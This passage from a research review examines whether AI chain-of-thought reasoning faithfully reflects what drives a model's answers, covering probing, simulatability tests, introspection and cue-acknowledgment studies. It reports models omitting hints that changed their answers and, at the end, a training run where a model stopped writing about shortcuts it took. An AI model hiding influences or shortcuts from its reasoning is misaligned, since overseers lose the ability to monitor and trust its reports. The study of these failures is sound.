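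A probe might also score near chance because it is too weak to find the answer. To test this, Han and colleagues added a representation of the right candidate to Qwen's activations and retrained the probe. It recovered the final answer 97.5% of the time with this signal at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, 24.9% at a thirtieth, and 22.1% with no signal added. The probe can therefore detect a fairly weak signal of this kind, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still store its answer in a different form.

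The model may also not have decided on an answer yet. Llama-3.1-8B got 51.1% of these puzzles right with reasoning but only 17.8% without it, which is chance level. If a model is still working out the answer when it names a wrong candidate, a probe for its final answer should fail.

The experiment shows that the coming word is easy to read at these tokens, but not that ordinary answer probes read it, since Han and colleagues trained the two probes separately. A more direct test would check whether a probe trained on final answers throughout the reasoning outputs a wrong candidate just before the model names one.

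### When the final answer is easier to read

Han and colleagues got the opposite result when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions. This time they used an attention probe over all the tokens so far, as Boppana and colleagues did. They tested it wherever the next option letter appeared within 64 tokens and differed from the final answer.

The baseline was to always guess the most common letter. Averaged over 467 questions, the probe for the next letter beat this baseline by 23.0 percentage points, and the probe for the final answer beat it by 62.8. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe beat it by 40.2 points. Repeating the last letter mentioned beat it by only 17.5 points. So on these questions the final-answer probe was reading more than the next word, though the results don't show when the model decided.

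The size of the difference is less informative than its direction, because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain of thought while the next letter keeps changing. Even a predictor that always guessed the best single letter for each question would get only 57.7% of the next letters right.

We don't know why the order reversed, because the experiments differed in model, task, prompt, tokens tested, type of probe, definition of the next mention and whether the model's thinking mode was on. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of model and task by testing two models on both tasks, but their next-mention probes didn't train reliably on DecisionDepth. They don't treat this as evidence that the information was missing, which seems right, since the simpler probe had read it almost perfectly on the same kind of puzzle.

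Only the exploratory part of the comparison produced results. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also favored the final answer, by 35.6 points at the earlier of two layers, so a difference between the models probably doesn't explain everything. The task is a plausible cause, because models can often answer MMLU questions immediately but apparently need to reason through DecisionDepth puzzles.

### Changing the activations

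Neither probe shows whether the model uses the information. Han and colleagues tried steering Qwen3.5-4B's activations toward a different candidate. They first checked the method at the point where the model writes its final answer, and it changed the answer in none of 400 cases. Because the method failed this check, they drew no causal conclusion from the steering test and don't treat the result as evidence against the successful steering by Cox and colleagues.

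They then ran an exploratory experiment that replaced the activations at one layer just before the model named a candidate. When the replacement activations came from just before the model named a different candidate, the next name switched to that candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when they came from a random place in the same chain. This is close to what we would expect, because activations just before a word have to help produce it. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. This suggests the next name and the final answer can vary separately, although the model could still use its earlier reasoning.

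Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used an intervention to create labels for their probes. They copied activations from each token of a chain of thought into a second run, in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labeled the activations "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. On new questions, linear probes distinguished the two with an average AUC across 25 tasks of 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

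Unlike labels based on the final answer, these labels record what the activations can make a model do. But they don't fully solve the next-word problem. Activations taken just before the right answer appears in the reasoning may produce that answer in the second run because it was the next word.

Reading activations well before any candidate appears should help, because information about upcoming words usually fades quickly with distance. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that in ordinary text, probes predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline based on word frequencies. But in rhyming couplets, probes at the line break could often predict the rhyme at the end of the second line, about eight tokens later. Similarly, when a model discusses options A to D in order, the option it will mention next is predictable well in advance.

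The couplets also show that a model may not use what a probe can read about an upcoming word. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Replacing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so these two models took the rhyme from that word.

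### Readable carries and unsettled answers

Dalton compared probes with forced answers on addition problems, using the earlier and finished versions of Olmo 3. The probes predicted the digits of the sum and the carry, which is the 1 that passes to the next column when a column adds up to ten or more.

| What the probe predicts | Where | Most common label | Earlier version | Finished version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
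| Carry into a column | End of prompt | 57.3% | 71.1% | 73.8% |
| Carry into a column | Two-thirds through reasoning | 57.3% | 57.2% | 60.8% |
| Digit of the sum | End of prompt | 25.2% | 22.8% | 22.7% |
| Digit of the sum | Two-thirds through reasoning | 25.2% | 19.4% | 20.6% |

The probes did about equally well on both versions, and both versions' forced answers showed the same dip in accuracy partway through the reasoning. Dalton counts a model as committed from the first point after which every forced answer is correct. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of cases met this standard, regardless of which version wrote the reasoning and which one answered. At 80% of the way through, at most 44.4% did.

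Dalton concludes that decoding relevant information from the activations does not show that the model has committed to an answer, because a probe may read that information while the answer is still unstable. The principle is sound, but the carry results test it only indirectly. A carry only partly determines the sum, and the probes for the sum's digits did worse than always guessing the most common digit. The carry probes also lost most of their advantage during the reasoning, so the information they read was not stable either.

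Dalton's strict definition makes commitment look late. A chain that ends with a wrong answer never counts as committed, and a single wrong forced answer near the end moves the commitment point to after that answer. Scalena and colleagues placed commitment near the middle of the reasoning on average, but they looked for the largest jump in confidence and excluded questions that the model could already answer without reasoning.

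Dalton also shifted the activations along the carry probe's direction to imitate the opposite carry. This moved the models toward the corresponding answer no more than shifts in random directions did. The test changed only one token at one layer, so the models may still use carry information spread over several tokens or layers.

### Older controls for probes

Researchers had developed several checks on probes before they applied them to chains of thought. A probe may learn the task instead of reading the result from the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary a part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can then label new sentences correctly only by memorizing each word's tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags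 minus its accuracy on the random ones.

On activations from ELMo, a linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo had computed.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. For example, ELMo's activations identify the word, which makes the word's random tag easier to memorize. A probe that reads the coming word can still pass a random-tag control, because it relies on information in the activations.

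Another concern is how much training data or how complex a probe it took to reach a given accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who has only the activations. One version works as follows:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without using a probe. With 45 parts of speech, each label costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
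2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, the same log loss used to measure usable information.
4. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and repeat until none remain.

The fewer examples a probe needs to learn the pattern, the more labels it saves bits on. At ELMo's word level, a neural probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so judging by accuracy alone, the activations would seem to encode the random tags better. But the real tags took 173,000 bits to send and the random ones 302,000. In the next layer, the real tags took 96,000 bits and the random ones 515,000. This measure would not reveal that a probe is reading the next word either, because a probe should easily learn to read that word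 just before it appears.

Amnesic probing, the removal method that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, tests whether the model uses the information at all. Across six grammatical and naming properties, they found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reached a similar conclusion by varying a model's training task, and found that a probe could read a property about equally well whether or not the task required it.

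Removal can also destroy more than the intended property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the property's correct values back to the model and retrained its final stage. For detailed parts of speech, word-prediction accuracy rose from 12.3% to 92.7%, close to the original 94.1%. For grammatical relations, it recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had probably destroyed other useful information too.

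*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than removing the property with the original method, but this did not happen with either of two more precise methods. Even a precise removal could mislead just before a candidate's name, because deleting information about the answer there may change the next word and all the reasoning that follows from it.

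## Predicting answers to changed questions from an explanation

Leakage-adjusted simulatability sorts explanations after the fact by whether they give away the answer. Another approach has the predictor read the model's explanation for one question and then guess the model's answer to a related question, called a counterfactual input. The predictor can no longer rely on copying the stated answer, so the reasons in the explanation matter more.

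In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied this test to language models and called it counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are correct.

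Chen and colleagues scored explanations on precision and generality. Precision is how often the model answers a changed question as people would infer from the explanation, and generality is how varied the questions are that the explanation covers. Explanations from GPT-4 and other models had low precision, and the more plausible ones were no more precise. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the explanations more useful for predicting the models' answers.

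### Normalized simulatability gain

Precision doesn't show how much an explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed correctly without it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often the reader guessed correctly without the explanation. They tested 18 target models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, such as patients or employees, and the model has to predict something about each person, for example whether a patient has heart disease. The changed question describes another person in the same dataset who differs in at most two features. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars, which the researchers paired differently.

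Five language models served as predictors. Each saw the original question, the target model's answer to it and the changed question, and guessed the target's answer to the changed question. It then guessed again with the explanation added. The score is

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third, so on balance the explanation has removed a third of the predictor's errors. A gain of 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it lowered accuracy.

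| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. The gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% when normalized. They also varied between datasets, from 6.0% on the car dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, some small models' explanations made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

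Predictors usually can't get a perfect score because the target models' answers are partly random. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly and calculated that a predictor that always guessed the model's most common answer would score 77.8%. The actual score was 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

The score also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2%, which are normalized gains of about 34% and 23%. The weaker predictors often expected the target's answer to change when it stayed the same. Qwen3-32B made this error in 38.8% of such cases without the explanation and 20.4% with it, so some of the measured gain comes from correcting the error. The accuracy of a rule that always repeats the target's first answer would be a useful extra baseline, because that rule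 never makes this error.

### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the target model. For GPT-5.2, the rate was 7.7%.

In one dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. If it continues, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same two choices. Both models chose the option that killed the men each time, which suggests that gender mattered more than the stated principle. But each model answered each question only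 once, so we would need repeated runs to rule out chance.

In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to guess from 1994 census data whether a woman in an executive job earned over $50,000. It said yes for a white woman who had never married, and its explanation mainly cited her occupation, without mentioning race or marital status. But it said no for a Black divorced woman with the same job and education. Since race and marital status changed at once, we can't tell which one affected the answer.

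Such cases don't seem typical. Across the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that these explanations come mostly from models' trouble describing how they weigh relevant facts, and less from hidden social bias.

The term "highly misleading" may be too strong for some of these explanations. The definition counts every case in which all five predictors ended up wrong, even if they were already wrong before reading the explanation.

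### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models from each family.

| Family of target model | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, outside explanation |
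|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations helped predictors more in every family, even when the outside explanation came from a stronger model. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasized her low salary in an entry-level job despite her age and degree. The changed question gave her a longer time at the company and a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 then predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right from each model's own explanation, and both wrong when Mayne and colleagues swapped the explanations.

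However, the outside explanations provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the target model writing the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a larger difference with chains of thought. Their predictor, GPT-5-mini, predicted how a model would answer a second question about the same passage. A chain of thought from Llama-3-8B raised exact matches by 24.0 percentage points when Llama was the target, and by an average of 18.2 points when other models were. They conclude that most of the useful content concerned the task, and a smaller part was specific to the model.

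Leakage can also return if the two questions are very similar. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought for the first question already includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini could therefore predict that the target would decline to answer, without learning much about how the target reasons.

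### Privileged access

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage of models' own explanations as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer can't get. A model that reasons before answering could draw on its reasoning text when it explains itself, but they think this doesn't fully account for the advantage, because the Gemma models, which don't write such reasoning first, also had an advantage of 1.7 points.

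*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model must report on itself better than another model that has the same outside information. The experiment with swapped explanations doesn't meet this standard, because the outside models were explaining their own answers and hadn't seen how the target model answered other questions. GPT-5.2's explanation may fit GPT-5.2 better because a model that gives weight to time at the company when it predicts also tends to mention it when it explains. That wouldn't require the model to observe how it reached a particular answer.

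Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a more direct test. They trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical situations, and other models to predict the same behavior. The models predicting themselves did better, and Binder and colleagues argued that these models were using privileged access.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that other differences between two models, such as their training data, could produce this result without any introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes work finding that models predict the outputs of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. A model is most similar to itself, and models predicted themselves no better than this similarity would lead us to expect. Lindsey still thinks models are better at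 predicting themselves, because they have access to their own learned concepts, but doesn't think these experiments show that models are aware of their own processing.

Later experiments have mostly failed to find that models have an advantage in predicting their own behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on data about the other. After the same training, each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also used training to improve models' predictions of their own behavior, but found no consistent sign that privileged access caused the improvement.

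Models can also mispredict their own answers in simple cases. Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to a math problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. When shown the edit and asked whether it would change their answer, both models predicted that it would not.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) comes closest to the comparison missing from the work on explanations. It gave an outside model and the target the same record of the target's past behavior, and had both predict how the target would behave on new questions. The outside model's predictions correlated with the actual behavior at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the target's own. These predictions concern general tendencies, so the result doesn't refute the finding that a model's own explanations contain some extra information. But it makes privileged access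 a less likely reason for that finding, and suggests that an outside model that had read the target's answers might explain them just as well.

### Choosing the changed questions

How much an explanation seems to help depends on how the experimenter changes the question. When Mayne and colleagues let the changed questions differ from the original in up to three or five features instead of one, the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B fell. We would expect this, because an explanation of one case is less informative about a very different one.

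A distant question may also depend on beliefs that the explanation doesn't mention. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from Chen and colleagues in which a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is accurate, we can't predict the model's answer without knowing how much it believes a dollar bill weighs.

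Mayne and colleagues used real records because automatic edits can create cases that make no sense, such as an executive who earns an entry-level salary. When they instead had a language model write changed versions of questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. The topic changed as well as the method, so we don't know which caused the drop.

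Some tasks may suit the test better than others. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended it to longer texts by checking whether the output for a new input contained the items that an explanation had identified as important. It contained 81% to 89% of them for news summaries and 51% to 59% for medical advice, depending on the type of explanation. A rule such as "include the key event" applies to almost any news story, while advice about a blocked nose depends on particular symptoms and medical facts.

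### People and language models as predictors

People may benefit much less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of its answer to a related question. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

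One participant correctly predicted GPT-4's answer about whether police work is dangerous, then changed the prediction because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. That comparison didn't determine GPT-4's answer. Explanations helped more when they stated a criterion that participants could apply directly to the new question.

Hong and Roth also used two language models as judges, with explanations from three models. Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by about 32 percentage points for the weaker judge and 16 for the stronger one. These gains may be inflated because the judges could apparently decline to guess. Before seeing the explanations, the weaker judge got only 40.5% right on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected by chance. If declining counted as wrong, an explanation could raise the judge's score just by making it guess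 more often. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human reader.

Language models can also ignore explanations and solve the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, on test cases chosen so that each classifier was right half the time. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the text, the task and the label names scored above 70%, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions. For a classifier of professions, two sets of explanations led to the same score, although one linked dentists to dentistry and teeth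 and the other gave "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against dentist.

Replacing the label names with codes such as "Class_1" stops predictors from solving the task directly, but it also reintroduces leakage. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that revealed only which label each code stood for, and these beat the explanations from every real method of explaining the classifier.

World knowledge is a smaller problem in Mayne and colleagues' study, because the predictor has the same knowledge with and without the explanation. The target models were also right only 39% to 68% of the time on average, so always predicting the correct answer would work poorly. But an explanation could still help by reminding the predictor of relevant facts. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) point out that a calculus lesson would help someone predict a model that usually gets calculus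 questions right, even though the lesson contains nothing about the model.

Mills and colleagues therefore used questions without objective answers, such as moral dilemmas. None of the kinds of explanation they tested improved predictions of two small models' answers on average. Their predictor, GPT-4, also saw the target's answers to ten similar questions, whereas Mayne and colleagues' predictors saw only one. An explanation may add little once a predictor has several examples of the target's behavior, but the two studies' results could also differ because Mills and colleagues studied older models.

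### Predicting a policy without describing the computation

An explanation can let us predict every answer without telling us how the model computes it. For the exclusive-or model, the explanation "I output 1 when the bits differ" would let us predict all the outputs. But the model might compare the bits, add them and check whether the sum is odd, or look up the answer in a table with four entries. The explanation describes the model's policy, which is the same for all three computations.

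Mayne and colleagues describe an explanation that allows perfect prediction as perfectly faithful, which is true only if faithfulness means describing the policy correctly. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation more carefully, as a claim about behavior that experiments can test, separate from any account of the model's internal computation. In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing the function call randomNum(10, 2), where the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers that the function returns. When Karvonen and colleagues renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 responses. This is strong evidence that the names caused the mistake, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model when it read them.

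This limitation matters more now that researchers train models to produce reasoning that makes their behavior easier to predict, as in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026).

An honest explanation can also get no credit. In another car dilemma, GPT-5.2's explanation was that the two outcomes were equally bad and its choice was arbitrary. If so, nobody can reliably predict its next choice, and the explanation can't improve the predictor's accuracy. To test the claim, we would have to run the model many times on the same question and see whether its choices vary.

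## Training reasoning to predict the model's behavior

We can more easily judge whether a chain of thought leaves something out if we already know one thing that influenced the answer. In a cue test, the experimenter asks a question once as it stands and once with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model answers A without the hint and B with it, the hint probably caused the change. The experimenter then checks whether a reader could tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer.

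Turpin and colleagues used this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and found that hints in the prompt regularly changed models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

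Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge using a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When adding a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment, though a short answer may leave out the hint along with most of the reasoning.

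These rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the results differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Researchers disagree about what it means when the reasoning doesn't mention a hint. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that such reasoning may be incomplete without being false. A few sentences can't list everything that affected a computation spread across a whole network, but the factors they do name may still be correct.

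Zaman and Srivastava's main experiments used three small models, three sets of questions and three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer given in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking the suggested option. In every combination, at least 80% of the chains of thought that switched to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint. They then looked for signs that the reasoning in these chains of thought still mattered.

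They began with two other tests of faithfulness. In the first, replacing the silent reasoning with "..." changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. The second trains a model to forget one reasoning step and checks whether its immediate answer changes. In at least half of the cases where this test applied, forgetting at least one of the steps changed Llama-3.2-3B's immediate answer.

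Next, they sampled 128 chains of thought per question, kept only those that switched to the hinted answer, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. With the professor's opinion as the hint and *k* = 16, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two models. With the other hints, it hardly rose as *k* increased. Where it did rise, Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the chains were incomplete, because further attempts can mention what one attempt omitted.

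This is weak evidence, since a measure like this rises with *k* almost automatically. If a model mentions the hint in one chain out of ten, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But a person checking the model's reasoning usually reads one chain. Zaman and Srivastava reply that if mentions were random, the curves for all three hints should rise similarly. However, the curve for a hint the model almost never mentions will stay flat even if mentions are random.

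Their last experiment separates two ways in which a hint can affect the answer. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer, given a question and a chain of thought. Then

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, reasoning written without it) − *p*(question without hint, reasoning written without it)

indirect effect = *p*(question without hint, reasoning written with it) − *p*(question without hint, reasoning written without it).

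Suppose *p* is 0.10 when neither the question nor the reasoning involves the hint. If adding the hint to the question alone raises *p* to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If swapping in only the reasoning produced with the hint raises *p* to 0.45, the indirect effect is 0.35. The professor's opinion had a significant indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The effect of the metadata hint was mostly direct, while that of the black squares was mostly indirect.

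This result is more convincing because it comes from an intervention. It shows that the reasoning affected the answer, but not that a reader could have detected the hint's influence. When the model argues for B because a hint said a professor favored B, its reasoning can lead it to answer B and still convince a reader that it would have chosen B without the hint. For predicting the model's answer without the hint, such an incomplete account is as misleading as a false one.

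The language model that judged whether the reasoning mentioned the hint was also unreliable. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from the same cases, about 16% of the chains contained a mention, so always answering "no mention" would have matched the human labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their first two tests on chains that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

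### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

Instead of checking whether the reasoning mentions a cue, we can check whether it helps someone predict the model's answer without the cue. Hase and Potts turned this test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. Another language model, the simulator, makes the predictions. With cues, the method works as follows:

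1. The target model answers a question that contains a cue, and the same question without the cue.
2. The simulator reads the question with the cue, the model's answer and its reasoning, and predicts the answer without the cue.
3. The simulator predicts again without seeing the reasoning.
4. If the prediction from the reasoning was wrong, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence openly. It gets up to ten attempts to make the simulator predict correctly.
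5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading original less likely. The whole procedure repeats for up to six rounds.

Hase and Potts measure how much the reasoning helps the simulator as F(reasoning) − F(answer only), where F is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. This difference is similar to the gain in leakage-adjusted simulatability. In training, they give extra weight to cases where the reasoning changes the simulator's prediction from wrong to correct (a difference of 1) or from correct to wrong (−1).

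One physics question asked how doubling the Sun's mass would change its pull on Mars, with the options "four times as strong" (A) and "twice as strong" (B). A planted comment marked A as correct and included the words "do not show to LLM". Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b wrote only that the correct answer was A. After training, it worked out that the pull would double, noted that the comment "seems wrong physically", and chose A anyway. The simulator could then predict that the model would answer B without the comment.

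All the questions had two options, so the simulator only had to judge whether the cue had changed the answer. Plain accuracy would be a poor score for this. If cues change 16% of answers, a simulator that always predicts "no change" is right 84% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore used the g-mean:

g-mean = √(share of changed answers detected × share of unchanged answers recognized).

A simulator that always predicts "no change" detects none of the changed answers, so its g-mean is 0.

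### Results on cues and other changes

For gpt-oss-120b, training raised the g-mean by about 35 points on MMLU and by 31 to 48 points on four other question sets. The paper's abstract calls the 35 points "accuracy". On SNLI, the share of changed answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those rates imply a g-mean gain of nearly 60 points, above the reported range, so they may come from a different run.

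The improvement carried over to new subjects. Hase and Potts trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b on MMLU questions with cues and tested it on three other sets:

| Test questions | g-mean before | g-mean after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.0% | 79.1% |
| ARC (school science) | 54.7% | 89.8% |
| Everyday moral judgments | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| Medical exams | 24.7% | 71.8% |

Asking for faithful reasoning helped much less than training did. For Qwen3-235B, the most effective prompt described the simulation test and raised the g-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by about 36 points.

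Rewriting misleading reasoning was also about five times as fast as reinforcement learning alone, which samples several chains of thought and rewards the ones that help the simulator. Rewriting reached a g-mean of 78% after two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On cues not used in training, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning stalled around 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while with rewriting the average was 133.

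The method largely failed on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the g-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favored an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Hase and Potts trained the model directly on cues against an answer, and it learned the training examples perfectly but largely failed to generalize to new questions. They suspect that negation is the problem. The failure is more surprising because there were only two options, so an argument against one was also an argument for the other.

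For more general changes to a question, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. One SNLI premise describes a man with a backpack looking at white objects on the ground, and the hypothesis is that he is hiking. Before training, the model said the hypothesis didn't follow, because he might be on a street. So the simulator expected the answer to change when the premise put him on a mountain trail, but it stayed the same. After training, the model wrote that he might just be standing, and the simulator predicted its answer correctly.

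Another experiment may explain why these gains were so small. Hase and Potts put the cue in the second question instead of the first, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. It could only guess which cue to discuss, and a wrong guess didn't help the simulator. General changes pose a similar problem, because a chain of thought can't cover every possible change.

### What the score means after training

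When we test a fixed model, better predictions from its reasoning mean that the reasoning is more informative about its behavior. During training, the behavior can change too. *Position* (Pres, Li et al., 2026) distinguishes training that makes a model's descriptions of itself fit its behavior from training that makes its behavior fit the descriptions. Either kind of training can improve predictions of the model's behavior from its reasoning.

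On cues, the g-mean of predictions made without the reasoning stayed about the same, so the gains came from changes in the reasoning. But on general changes to legal questions and everyday moral judgments, predictions made without the reasoning also improved, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict, and the reasoning added no more than before. The reasoning's contribution did grow on SNLI, from 1.5 to 2.4 points, and on questions about justice, from 1.5 to 3.

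The training can encourage a model to follow cues. Reasoning can correct the simulator only when its prediction from the answer alone is wrong, which usually means that the cue changed the answer. Giving these cases extra weight therefore rewards the model both for reporting the cue's influence and for being influenced. Hase and Potts chose a weight that kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, and they warn that a higher weight can increase that rate.

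The physics example is ambiguous for a related reason. The model may have already been comparing its own answer with the comment, and training taught it to write the comparison down. Or training may have taught it a new procedure: solving the problem first and then deferring to the comment. In both cases the new reasoning predicts the trained model's behavior, but only in the first does it describe how the model reached its answer before this training.

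### Penalizing what the reasoning reveals

Training can also make reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

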